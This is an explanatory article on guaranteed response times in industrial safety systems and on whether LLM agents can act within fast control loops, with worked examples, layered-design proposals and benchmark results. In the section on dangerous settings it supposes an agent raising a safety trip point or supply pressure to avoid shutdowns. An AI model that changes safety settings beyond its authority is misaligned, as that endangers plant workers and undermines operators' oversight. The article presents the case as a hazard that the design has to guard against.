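# Guaranteed response times in safety-critical agents, and human oversight at sub-second speeds

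## Response deadlines in industrial control, and what human oversight means

A guaranteed response time is an upper limit on how long a system takes to react to an event, and it holds every time, not only on average. Chemical plants, power grids, industrial robots and aircraft all contain equipment that needs such a limit, because some physical processes do harm unless something stops them within a fixed time. That time is often too short for a person to notice that anything is wrong, so for decades engineers have left the response to automatic equipment.

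The same problem arises with agents, which are software that observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. A fixed program that shuts a valve at a certain pressure is an agent, and so is a learned agent, whose choices come from a trained model such as a neural network or a large language model (LLM). Human oversight is how people keep control of agents, by approving their actions, watching them, stopping them, setting their limits or reviewing what they did. Oversight takes time, which a short deadline may not allow.

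### Deadlines and averages

Engineers in real-time computing, which deals with programs that have time limits, classify deadlines by what happens when an answer is late. Under a hard deadline, a single miss counts as a failure, as when a valve must shut before a vessel bursts. Under a firm deadline, a late answer is worthless, but an occasional miss does no lasting damage. For example, a program that tracks parcels on a conveyor belt can discard one late camera image and use the next. Under a soft deadline, a late answer loses only some of its value, as when an operator's screen refreshes a second late but is still useful.

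Three further terms describe a system's timing. Latency is the time from an input to the response it causes. Jitter is the variation in latency between responses. Worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. The full response takes longer than the computation because data also has to wait in queues and cross a network, and then equipment has to move.

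A controller with a fast average response time can still miss a hard deadline. Suppose two controllers must each respond within 100 ms. The first takes 20 ms in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 500 ms in the other, for an average of about 20.5 ms. The second always takes 80 ms. The first is nearly four times faster on average, but at ten responses a second it misses the deadline about once every 100 seconds, while the second never misses it. For Siemens safety controllers, *Configuring the safety program*, a part of the manual, requires plant designers to assume the maximum response time in every case, and that maximum must be shorter than the time for which the process can safely run without control.

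Average response times are even less useful for equipment that acts rarely. A safety function is an automatic action, separate from normal control, that brings a process to a safe state. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that IEC 61511, the international standard for safety functions in the process industries, has a category for those needed no more than once a year. A function used this rarely doesn't have many quick responses to offset a slow one. Tail latency, the latency of the slowest responses (for example the slowest 5 in 100), is a better guide than the mean, but it only measures past responses. A hard deadline requires a bound on how long any response can take, and whether anyone can establish one for a learned agent is disputed.

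### Delay inside a control loop

Delay can also do damage when no single response counts as late. A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a process, computing a correction and applying it. A car's cruise control, for example, reads the speed, compares it with the chosen speed and adjusts the throttle many times a second. Each correction is based on a slightly old measurement. If the process is swinging back and forth, the correction therefore comes late in the swing. If it comes late enough, it pushes in the same direction as the swing and enlarges it.

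Control engineers measure the danger with two quantities. The crossover frequency, w, in radians per second, is the frequency at which a disturbance returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at that frequency before the returning signal reinforces the disturbance instead of opposing it.

A pure delay of T seconds shifts a signal in time without changing its size. For a wave of frequency w, the shift is w × T radians. In the usual notation, the delay multiplies the loop's response by e^(−jwT), which has magnitude 1 and angle −wT. Because the size does not change, the crossover frequency stays the same, and the phase margin shrinks by exactly w × T, with w equal to the crossover frequency.

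If a control loop has a crossover frequency of 10 rad/s (about 1.6 cycles per second) and a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians), an added delay of 0.785 / 10 = 0.0785 s, or about 79 ms, uses up the whole margin. A disturbance then oscillates without dying out, and with any more delay it grows. Half that delay, about 39 ms, cuts the margin to 22.5 degrees, which leaves the loop oscillating for some time after every disturbance.

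Designers can make a control loop more tolerant of delay by slowing it down. With the same 45-degree phase margin, a loop that crosses over at 1 rad/s becomes unstable only at 785 ms of added delay, while one that crosses over at 50 rad/s becomes unstable at about 16 ms. However, the slower loop leaves every disturbance uncorrected for longer, and some processes cannot be left uncorrected that long. An aircraft that is unstable by design will diverge if the corrections are too slow, however well the designer has tuned them. Jitter also changes the margin from cycle to cycle, so the designer has to allow for the longer delays.

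One late correction seldom ruins a loop, since another follows within milliseconds. An emergency shutdown usually gets a single chance.

### Process safety time

Process plants keep normal control and emergency shutdown in separate equipment. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) lists the layers of protection in the order they should act: the normal control system, alarms that call for an operator, automatic trips, and relief valves that let pressure out mechanically. A trip occurs when a safety function activates. Each safety function has its own sensor, computer and valve. The *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (Kenexis, 2017) explains that they are kept separate because whatever disrupts the normal controller should not also disable the safeguard.

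All these layers share the process safety time, which IEC 61511 defines as the period from a failure in the process or its normal control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A faster valve does not lengthen this time, because it is a property of the process only, according to a note to the definition that Primatech also reproduces.

In one example, a control valve fails open and gas enters a vessel faster than it leaves. The pressure starts at 10 bar and rises by 0.5 bar per second, so it reaches the vessel's limit of 15 bar in 10 s. This is the process safety time. The safety function trips at 12 bar, which the pressure reaches after 4 s, leaving 6 s for the function to respond.

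Several steps have to finish within those 6 s:

- The sensor registers the change, and a filter smooths out noise in its signal. This takes 0.3 s.
- A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer, reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs in a repeating scan. A reading that arrives just after a scan has begun waits for the next one, so the designer allows for two scans of 0.1 s each, or 0.2 s.
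- The output signal reaches the valve's drive in 0.1 s.
- The valve closes in 2.0 s.

The total is 2.6 s. The pressure has then reached at most 13.3 bar, and 3.4 s remain. The design passes.

The valve takes most of that time, which is typical. In a January 2025 podcast, Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, gives working figures of 100 to 300 ms for an ordinary electronic transmitter, the same for the safety computer, and about one second per inch of diameter for a valve (Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*). Temperature takes longer to measure than pressure because a thermometer usually sits inside a metal sleeve that has to warm up first. The table of typical values in PTQ (2025), the refining magazine that carried Gould's article, lists 5 to 40 s for such a sleeve. A faster computer would save only a few tenths of a second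 in chains like these.

If the valve in the example is a six-inch one, it takes 6.0 s to close at one inch per second, and the chain takes 6.6 s. The pressure reaches 15.3 bar before the valve has shut, which is above the vessel's limit. Yet 6.6 s is well below the process safety time of 10 s, so an engineer who compared only those two numbers would have approved the design. *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, states that a safeguard slower than the hazard gives no protection.

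Marszal objects that the standard requires each safety function to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time, even though part of that time passes before the function can detect that it has to act. In his example, the cooling pump of a chemical reactor fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, then the heat of reaction builds up and the temperature leaves its normal range. It later reaches the trip point, first in the vessel and then inside the sensor's sleeve. This sequence may take minutes, and the equipment has only the time between the trip and the rupture to respond. Marszal reports that the committee plans to add a term for this remaining time, "maximum equipment response time", and to keep the old term because so many people use it. The new term was not yet in force in February 2026, when the set of IEC 61511 documents that the IEC (2026) put on sale still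 contained the 2016 edition.

Much of the profession already counts from the trip, or from an alarm, but keeps the old name. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the IEC's definition but then calculates a different quantity, the limit minus the alarm set point, divided by the rate of change. For the vessel above, with the 12 bar trip as the set point, this formula gives (15 − 12) / 0.5 = 6 s, while the IEC's definition gives 10 s. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF response time*, the handbook for a software package that checks safety functions, also counts from the trip setting. Gould keeps the IEC's meaning but splits the total into time to trip and available response time, and regards the latter as the useful figure for design. That split seems the safest practice because readers can see which of the two numbers is the valve's deadline.

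### The half rule

A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should finish within half of the process safety time. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* justifies the rule by citing uncertainty in the process safety time. The starting point of that time is easy to confuse, and the page first places it at the moment when the safeguard has to act, then in the next paragraph at the failure.

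The rule allows 5 s (half of 10 s) if one counts from the failure, and 3 s (half of 6 s) if one counts from the trip. The original design takes 2.6 s and passes either way. With a valve that closes in 4.0 s, the chain takes 4.6 s and passes only if one counts from the failure. It would still finish 1.4 s before the vessel reached its limit. But if one counts from the failure, a function that acts too late can also pass. If the trip point were 14 bar instead of 12, only 2 s would remain after the trip, yet the 4.6 s chain would still pass, because it takes less than 5 s.

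Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for a British group of functional safety engineers, insists on counting from the trip, partly because nobody may know when the initiating failure happened. He also asks what the margin is for. His answer is ageing: valves stick, seals swell and sensors foul, so a function that is fast when new becomes slower over the years until someone restores it. On this view the margin should cover the slowing that engineers expect over the equipment's period of service. If a component takes T seconds when new and slows by G per cent of that figure each year, then after M years it takes

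T × (1 + G × M / 100).

The response times of the sensor, computer and valve must still add up to less than the time available after the trip, minus an allowance for a late trip caused by a small error in the set point. If the slowing compounds, the factor in brackets becomes the exponential e^(G × M / 100).

If the vessel's valve slows each year by 10 per cent of its original time, its 2.0 s become 4.0 s after ten years and the chain takes 4.6 s, still within the 6 s allowed. If the 10 per cent compounds, the valve takes about 5.4 s and the chain just over 6.0 s, which is too long. The half rule in effect assumes that every component, on every duty, slows by 10 per cent of its original time each year for ten years, or by about 7 per cent a year compounded. Dearden calls that rate "disconcertingly high" and proposes 0.5 per cent for parts with no reason to slow down and 2 per cent for valves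 on clean fluids, but keeps the high rate as a starting value where fouling is likely. He admits that the percentages are judgements, which engineers should replace with test results as these come in.

Marszal rejects the half rule. He argues that the whole function must take less time than is available, and that the useful work is telling each supplier how much of that time its component may use. The two positions are closer than they sound. A design that meets Marszal's requirement by a tenth of a second at installation will stop meeting it if the valve slows, and Dearden's method at least shows when that happens.

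Neither method helps if the estimate of the process safety time is wrong. In *Process Safety Time (PST)*, Soponpalarom (2026), an engineer at Chevron Thailand, compared two ways of calculating it for high-pressure trips. The simple method divides the amount of gas the vessel can still take by the largest credible net inflow, while the other simulates the process over time. For an inlet separator, the simple method gave 5.5 s and the simulation 15.3 s. For a suction scrubber, which removes liquid ahead of a compressor, they gave 4.6 s and 6.0 s. The simple method was more cautious in both cases, but by very different amounts. Soponpalarom also reports several cases in which the safeguard was slower than the process, sometimes because the plant no longer matched its original design assumptions. The presentation gives no count of these cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Barnard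 and Creel (2015), in *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*, observed that engineers often postpone the estimate or leave it out.

### How fast real systems have to be

Deadlines in industry range from microseconds to minutes. ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in France, is at the fast end, with automatic interlocks that protect the machine from its own plasma and magnets. *Verification and Validation of ITER Interlock System Fast Architecture according to IEC61508* (García Siguero, 2022) describes protection functions with hard limits of milliseconds and sometimes microseconds. Engineers choose the hardware by the deadline. ITER's *Control systems* describes a separate, slower design that runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), for functions that can take between 100 ms and 1 s. According to *Configurable real-time emergency pulse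 termination system for investment protection in ITER's interlock* (García Siguero, 2026), faster functions run on chips whose circuits engineers configure for the task, and some run on fixed wiring.

| Function | Time | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast protection functions at ITER | milliseconds, sometimes microseconds | required response | García Siguero |
| Programmable controller in a safety system | 0.1 to 0.3 s | typical response | Marszal |
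| Slower interlocks at ITER | 0.1 to 1 s | required response | ITER |
| Compressor overspeed trip | 1 to 2 s, or less | required response | Marszal |
| High-pressure trips on two gas vessels | 4.6 to 15.3 s | estimated process safety time | Soponpalarom |
| Chemical plant trip, default specification | under 10 s | required response | Marszal |
| Steam temperature trip at a refinery | 15 to 60 s | estimated response | PTQ |

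Power grids and robots fall towards the fast end of this range. A grid protection relay detects a short circuit and orders a breaker to open. Engineers measure its operating time in cycles of the alternating current, and one cycle at 50 Hz lasts 20 ms. The deadline for a robot's protective stop depends on distance. An arm moving at 1 m/s towards a person half a metre away leaves 0.5 s for detection, computation and braking together, and less if the person is also approaching.

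Most of the chemical plant figures are one second or longer, but even several seconds can be far too short for a person to respond. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three failures around a distillation column and found that all of them developed in much less than the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends allowing for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm could not count as a protective layer in those cases.

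### Forms of human oversight

Whether a person can oversee a process of this kind depends on the time available, which is how long they have before intervention can no longer prevent the harm, and the time required, which is how long they need to notice, understand, decide and act. Different forms of oversight need the person's attention at different points, so they vary in how much time they need while the process is running.

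A human is in the loop when an action takes effect only after a person has approved it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. People can also oversee the system beforehand, by deciding what it may do and the limits at which it must stop, or afterwards, by reviewing what it did and changing the system.

Chemical plants use all of these, often for the same piece of equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) reprints the IEC's 2003 guidance on applying the standard, which a 2016 edition has replaced, and gives an example of each. After a trip, the plant should normally restart only once an operator has taken a manual action. The human is in the loop, and the process can wait because it is already in a safe state. During operation, operators may have a manual shutdown that works independently of the safety computer,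 which puts the operators on the loop. Before operation begins, engineers specify the trip point, the safe state and the time within which the function must act. One sample requirement is that a valve closes within 5 s when a vessel reaches 100 bar. Once the plant is running, the operating company checks how often the safety function has been needed. If the rate is higher than the designers assumed, the function may need a stricter reliability target.

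In the vessel example, these forms of oversight give a person very different amounts of time to decide. If an operator had to approve the trip at 12 bar, the equipment would still need its 2.6 s, and the operator would have 3.4 s to notice the request, understand it and answer. The engineer who set the trip point at 12 bar could have spent a week choosing it.

Decisions made beforehand have a weakness, because they have to suit situations that nobody has yet seen. A lower trip point gives the equipment more time, but it also stops the plant for disturbances that normal control would have corrected. Gould describes a refinery steam system in which an unnecessary shutdown would have disrupted many other units. It uses two temperature settings. At the lower one, the safety function waits before it trips, which gives normal control a chance to recover from a mild failure. At the higher one, 400°C,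 it trips at once. People made this trade-off in advance, using a simulation of how fast the temperature would rise, so nobody has to judge whether a failure is mild or severe when it happens.

A fixed safety function like this is easy to oversee beforehand because one sentence can describe its behaviour, such as "at this pressure, close that valve within so many seconds." A learned agent chooses among many actions in situations its designers did not list, so its overseers cannot review every choice in advance. This leads to disagreement about whether a learned agent belongs in a fast control loop, whether engineers can build one that meets hard deadlines, and whether a simpler safeguard beside it could make its own speed matter less. People also disagree about what human overseers can still do when the agent acts faster than they can. Some hold that a person must be able to stop an action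 before it does harm, even if the process has to wait. Others would accept having people set limits beforehand and review records afterwards.

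## The view that learned agents should stay out of the fast control loop

On this view, conventional controllers and safety functions handle everything that must happen within milliseconds or seconds, because they already meet those deadlines. A learned agent advises the operators or adjusts the goals of the process on a slower cycle. If the agent is slow or gives no answer, the process still meets its deadlines.

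Latency is the clearest reason for this separation. Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help?*, timed 27 live calls to a small LLM and found a median of 2.8 s and a 95th percentile of 4.3 s. If the gas vessel described earlier needed such a call before its valve could close, the call would add to the 2.6 s the equipment already takes, out of the 6 s available after the trip. A median call would bring the total to 5.4 s, which is fast enough. A 4.3 s call would bring it to 6.9 s, and the pressure would reach about 15.5 bar, above the vessel's limit, before the valve shut. A few trial runs could easily miss a call this slow. Even 27 calls don't give an upper bound, since their 95th percentile depends on the two or three slowest.

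Inside a continuous control loop, a call would delay every correction. A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) tolerates 2.8 s of added delay only if its crossover frequency is below 0.785 / 2.8 = 0.28 rad/s, or about one cycle every 22 s. Some processes are that slow, so the objection applies only to learned agents in fast loops. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had an LLM set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig. They report that it performed about as well as a PID controller, the standard type in industry.

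### The nine-agency guidance

Nine government agencies from seven countries took a similar position in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings because an LLM can produce a plausible but false answer, a problem that a faster LLM would not solve.

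The agencies treat timing as a separate concern, warning that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial systems and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for both safety and latency reasons. Waiting for a person's approval slows the response, so this advice can only work for decisions that can wait, and in practice it pushes AI towards those decisions.

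CISA and its partners warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set the thresholds for doing so in advance.

The guidance is voluntary, and it allows for some learned models close to the equipment. The agencies note that some modern programmable controllers already run small, pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. They place LLMs mainly in a company's business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

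### How the layered design works

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026), a survey of LLMs in networked control, describes a fast inner loop that runs in milliseconds and an LLM that adjusts it every few seconds or minutes. In a plant that also has safety functions and human operators, the work divides roughly as follows, where a set point is the value a controller tries to hold.

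| Typical time | What acts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Conventional controller | How far to move a valve or motor to hold the set point |
| Milliseconds to seconds | Safety function | Whether to bring the process to a safe state |
| Seconds to minutes | Learned agent | Which set points, limits or operating mode to propose |
| Minutes or longer | People | What the agent may change, and whether to approve changes that can wait |

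For a single controller, the relation between the fast and slow parts simplifies to

u(t) = κ(x(t), θₖ).

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, θₖ is the latest settings accepted from the agent, κ is the fixed control law, and u(t) is the command to the equipment, which the agent never sends itself. The measurement changes every few milliseconds, while the settings stay the same until the agent's next answer. The settings can include set points, limits, the operating mode, and gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts.

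A proposal from the agent also needs a check before it takes effect. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built an LLM agent that recovers a process from faults, and their design shows the whole sequence:

1. The conventional controller keeps running with the settings it already has.
2. Monitoring software, which uses no LLM, compares the measurements with normal operation and calls the agent when it detects a fault.
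3. The agent receives the state of the plant and a description of its equipment, and proposes new set points or on/off commands.
4. A simulator predicts what the proposal would do. Fixed rules then compare the result with the plant's operating limits and its interlocks, which block actions that would be unsafe in the current state.
5. If the proposal passes, the plant carries it out. If it fails, the agent receives the reasons and tries again.
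6. If the agent finds no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

Designers disagree about what should happen when the agent's answer is late. In Du and Chan's model, the controller keeps its previous settings, as it would if a network had lost the message. This works when the old settings still suit the process. After a fault, those settings may be contributing to the problem, so handing over to a safety system is the better rule for fault recovery. The agent's time limit must then expire early enough for the safety system to finish its work.

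Even an answer that arrives on time is based on readings taken when the call began. If the vessel's inlet valve fails just after a 2.8 s call has begun, that call misses the failure. The next call detects it, but its answer arrives 5.6 s after the failure, and the safety function has already tripped at 4 s.

### Two tests of the design

Vyas and colleagues tested their agent on two simulated processes. One was a mixing plant with four tanks, where the agent chose which pumps and valves to switch on. The other was a cooled chemical reactor, where it chose set points for temperature, liquid level and inlet flow, and three PID controllers tracked them. The researchers injected faults such as a leak, a failed pump and a cooling valve stuck nearly closed.

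With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the agent succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing plant and 28 of 30 on the reactor. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 51 of 60 and 23 of 30. The paper's breakdown by fault covers only 50 of the 60 mixing runs, ten for each of five faults, so the totals for that plant may be unreliable.

GPT-4o-mini often switched on the mixing plant's degraded main pump along with the correct equipment. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, the model succeeded in only four of ten runs, mostly because the checks kept rejecting its proposals until it ran out of retries. A fixed fallback policy then took over. Vyas and colleagues counted those runs as failures even though the plant might have kept operating, so their success rates measure the agent's usefulness more than the plant's safety.

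Each LLM decision took 2 to 3 s on average, and a whole run took 33 to 52 s. The researchers consider this acceptable for batch processes and for supervising slow ones, but not for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

Zakerian's 27 calls come from a system in which self-driving vehicles send computing tasks, including obstacle detection, to nearby servers. A scheduler decides where and in what order the tasks run. Within it, a fixed program places every task, and LLM agents adjust the program's rules once for every 40 tasks, for example so that it drops less important tasks that cannot finish on time. With 200 tasks and four servers, this takes 27 calls. If the LLM's reply has not arrived, the program uses the last rules it received, or a default set. Zakerian expects late replies to be common, because at realistic traffic levels the next batch would be ready before the LLM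 had answered.

The scheduler therefore never waits for the LLM, but the LLM also does little to improve its results. Across 60 simulated cases with a steady workload, the fixed program completed 90.2 per cent of the safety-critical tasks on time, and adding the LLM agents did not improve that rate. Zakerian then added a surge of 40 urgent tasks. The fixed program's rate fell to 75.7 per cent, and the LLM agents raised it to 76.3 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, since a schedule computed with full knowledge of the future would have reached about 83 per cent. When a server failed instead, the agents made no significant difference.

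The gain might be even smaller in practice. Zakerian measured it with stored LLM replies and timed the live calls separately, so the result may not reflect the effect of working with an outdated policy. The study provides stronger evidence that a slow agent can be added without causing missed deadlines than that adding one is worthwhile.

### Guarantees and distance from the fast loop

Du and Chan generalise from systems like these. Their thesis is that the more tightly designers couple an LLM to the fast loop, the weaker the guarantees they can give. They illustrate it with three systems:

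- LLM4PLC uses an LLM to write a programmable controller's code before the plant runs. Engineers can verify the finished code with established methods, and the LLM has no part in running it. Du and Chan rate this as a proof-level guarantee.
- SayCan uses an LLM to plan a robot's next steps on a timescale of seconds. A filter removes steps that the robot cannot carry out in its current situation. Du and Chan class this as runtime assurance, in which a safeguard checks an untrusted component during operation.
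- RT-2 turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements in less than a second. It has essentially no formal guarantees.

The SayCan rating seems generous, because its filter is itself a learned model.

The argument for the thesis starts from the size of the LLM's error, δ, which is the difference between the agent's settings and the ideal settings. If the command to the equipment changes by at most L for each unit of change in the settings, the error changes the command by at most L × |δ|. For example, if L is 2 per cent of valve opening per degree, a temperature set point that is wrong by 3 degrees moves the valve by at most 6 per cent. Engineers already know how to design controllers that stay close to their target under a disturbance of limited size.

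The argument fails if the error has no known limit, and Du and Chan report that nobody has established a general limit for LLMs. An LLM can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its confidence is a poor guide to its error. The layered design partly avoids this problem because a fixed check can reject any setting outside an approved range, which limits the error in an accepted setting to the width of that range. An LLM that drives the equipment directly has no controller below it, so safety depends on a filter that can check each command in time.

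This result is weaker than it may sound. Du and Chan call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem, and they found almost no published stability proofs for systems with an LLM in the loop. Their thesis also rests on classifying existing systems. Nobody moved the same model closer to the equipment and measured how its guarantees changed. The developers of a system such as RT-2 may never have sought such guarantees.

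Du and Chan think the separation reflects limits on what engineers can prove today, which further work might remove. They argue that an LLM could move closer to the fast loop if it were small enough to meet the loop's deadline, a fast certified filter checked its output, and researchers could bound its error.

### Dangerous settings chosen slowly

An agent on a slow cycle can still make a choice that causes a fast accident. Suppose the agent is allowed to change the vessel's trip point, and raises it from 12 to 14 bar to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. As before, that leaves only 2 s after a trip, which is too little time for the equipment to respond. The agent may have spent ten minutes on the decision, and the inlet valve may fail weeks later.

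Supporters of the separation can easily reply to this case that a learned agent should have no access to the settings of a safety function. Plants already keep safety functions separate from normal control.

A harder case is one in which the agent shortens the process safety time without changing the safety function or its settings. Suppose the agent raises the gas supply pressure to increase production. If a valve then fails open, it admits more gas, and the vessel's pressure rises by 1.5 bar per second instead of 0.5. The pressure goes from the 12 bar trip to the 15 bar limit in 2 s, which is again too fast for the equipment. Du and Chan describe a related danger in networks, where one wrong configuration can misdirect many control loops at once.

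*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, argues that a correct diagnosis is not enough and that an agent's proposals should each be judged by their consequences. An agent may recognise a loss of cooling and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect sensor, exceeds its authority or comes too late.

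Misra and colleagues' framework distinguishes three levels of authority: an agent may only advise, propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or propose actions within a fixed operating range. Conditions in the plant can reduce this authority, but the agent cannot extend it by claiming that an emergency requires more. A proposal has to pass every hard check, so a good diagnosis cannot make up for a forbidden action. Waiting, asking for verification and calling a person count as valid proposals. ADMITBench evaluates agents offline, and Misra and colleagues warn that a good result does not certify a plant or permit anyone to deploy an agent.

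Checks of this kind can miss dangers that depend on failures they don't include. A simulation of the vessel in normal operation would show no problem with the higher supply pressure, because the danger appears only if the simulated inlet valve also fails. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled.

Engineers can do part of this work before the agent starts. The vessel has 3 bar between its trip point and its limit, and its equipment needs 2.6 s, so the pressure must not rise faster than 3 / 2.6 = 1.15 bar per second after a failure. The engineers can work out which supply pressures satisfy that condition, subtract a margin, and forbid the rest. The agent's slow cycle leaves time to apply the limit and, if necessary, ask a person.

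### Emergencies that leave the agent no time

Keeping learned agents out of the fast control loop also gives up any help they could provide in a fast emergency. A safety function usually has one response, such as closing a valve, and it gives that response even when a milder one would have avoided a shutdown. Some systems also have no simple safe state. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop while someone works out what is wrong.

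Supporters can answer that the plant can still use much of the agent's ability if the agent does its work in advance, and would give up only the agent's improvisation. Vyas and colleagues suggest that processes with millisecond deadlines would need responses worked out offline, and LLM4PLC shows how an LLM can help write a program that engineers verify before use.

Improvisation is also the hardest ability to test. Rare faults supply little data, and simulators are least likely to include unfamiliar ones. If a plant can reach a safe state quickly, it is usually better to risk an unnecessary shutdown than an untested manoeuvre. This reply is much weaker for the aircraft. The small benefit that Zakerian found during the surge doesn't settle the matter either, because the study tested agents that adjust rules between batches, and a faster agent might have recovered more.

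The latency argument applies mainly to models that take seconds to answer. A small neural network can run within milliseconds, as the pre-trained models in some programmable controllers suggest. Supporters of the separation have to argue against such a network on the grounds that its choices are hard to prove safe. Those who favour two-speed agents, which pair a fast learned component with a slower planner, think engineers can overcome this difficulty.

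## The view that agents can be built to act on time

Researchers who work on real-time agents think better design and training can correct lateness. Developers mostly train LLM agents on tasks where nothing changes while the agent thinks, such as writing code, so the training doesn't reward quick answers. An agent built for a changing world might think for as long as the situation allows and still act in time. If so, the case for keeping learned agents out of fast control would weaken as the agents improved.

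### Anytime algorithms

The idea is older than LLMs. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, studied problems where the time to respond varies and a good response is hard to work out. They proposed anytime algorithms, which return a result whenever a user interrupts them. How useful the result is depends on how long the algorithm has run. For example, a delivery planner could start with any route that reaches every address and keep swapping stops to shorten it. The driver can leave after a second with a poor route, or wait a minute for a good one.

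The best time for an algorithm to stop depends on the penalty for delay. Suppose an answer is worth 100 × (1 − e^(−t/2)) points after t seconds of thought, and each second of delay subtracts 10 points. The answer improves by 50 × e^(−t/2) points per second, which falls to 10 at t = 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 s. The algorithm should stop then, because more thought would add less than the delay subtracts. Under a hard deadline of 2 s, it has to stop earlier, with an answer worth 63 points instead of 80 before the delay penalty.

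An anytime algorithm replaces the risk of having no answer with the risk of having a poor one. This works well for planning a delivery route but less well for an emergency shutdown, where a wrong command may be as useless as a late one.

An LLM that reasons before it answers lacks this property. It writes its reasoning in tokens, the fragments of words that LLMs produce one at a time. It usually names an action only at the end, so if it is interrupted halfway, there is usually no action to carry out.

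### A game that does not wait

In an ordinary test, the environment shows the agent a situation, waits for an action and only then moves on, so a slow agent loses nothing. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, removed the wait. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym repeats this loop:

1. The game shows the agent the current state.
2. The agent has a fixed interval in which to think.
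3. If the agent has produced an action by the end of the interval, the game applies it. If not, the game applies a default action.
4. The game advances one step, even if the agent is still thinking.

The gym has three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, and a collision ends the game. In Overcooked, it prepares soup alongside a partner that follows a script. The default action is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand still in Overcooked.

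The clock counts tokens instead of seconds, so the results do not depend on hardware speed. Each step lasts 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues ran every agent 32 times in each setting, using eight versions of the game and four random seeds for the LLM. They converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1.

The agents use two DeepSeek models: V3, which answers without long reasoning, and R1, which reasons at length before answering. The reactive agent uses V3 and picks one action at every step. The planning agent uses R1 and may think for several steps of the game before it returns a sequence of moves. AgileThinker runs both models at once.

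With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy tasks to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When Wen and colleagues shortened the step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 on medium-difficulty tasks, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent scored 0.39 at every speed because its answers fitted into even the shortest step.

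One game of Snake shows how the simpler agents fail. The reactive agent heads for the nearest food and traps itself three moves later. The planning agent recognises the trap, but the position it is reasoning about is already two steps old. By the time it acts, the snake has moved on and hits a wall.

AgileThinker's combination of models helped when a task was both difficult and rushed, but other agents did better in some conditions. With 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent scored 0.96 in Snake and AgileThinker scored 0.83. On the easiest Snake tasks, the reactive agent scored 0.77 and AgileThinker scored 0.69.

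### AgileThinker's two threads

A thread is a computation that runs alongside others. AgileThinker has a planning thread, which uses R1, and a reactive thread, which uses V3. Suppose a step lasts 8,000 tokens and the reactive thread gets the last 2,000, which was about the best setting in Snake. One step then goes as follows:

1. When the step begins, the planning thread is still reasoning about an earlier position, and it continues.
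2. For the first 6,000 tokens, only the planning thread runs.
3. The reactive thread starts. It receives the latest position and everything the planning thread has written so far, finished or not, with a warning that this advice may be out of date.
4. The reactive thread chooses one move before the step ends.
5. The game applies the move and advances, while the planning thread carries on with its reasoning.

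In the Snake example, the planning thread had already found that the nearest food was a trap and that the snake could wait. The reactive thread read this and moved the snake towards safer food. The planner was using an outdated view of the board, but its conclusion about the trap still held. Because the reactive thread can extract a move from an unfinished plan, AgileThinker is in effect an anytime algorithm.

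The division of time between the two threads needs tuning. The reactive thread cannot take in the advice and choose a move with only 500 tokens, but if it has too many, it finishes early and misses anything the planning thread writes afterwards. Scores peaked at about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked, close to the length of the longest answers V3 wrote without a limit. A designer therefore has to know how long the longest answers are, not just the average length.

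AgileThinker also uses more computing power than an agent with one model. To check whether this explained its success, Wen and colleagues made its threads take turns, so that together they produced no more tokens than one model would. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose from 0.54 to 0.58 in Snake. All three scores were still higher than either simpler agent's.

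### Why cutting off the reasoning failed

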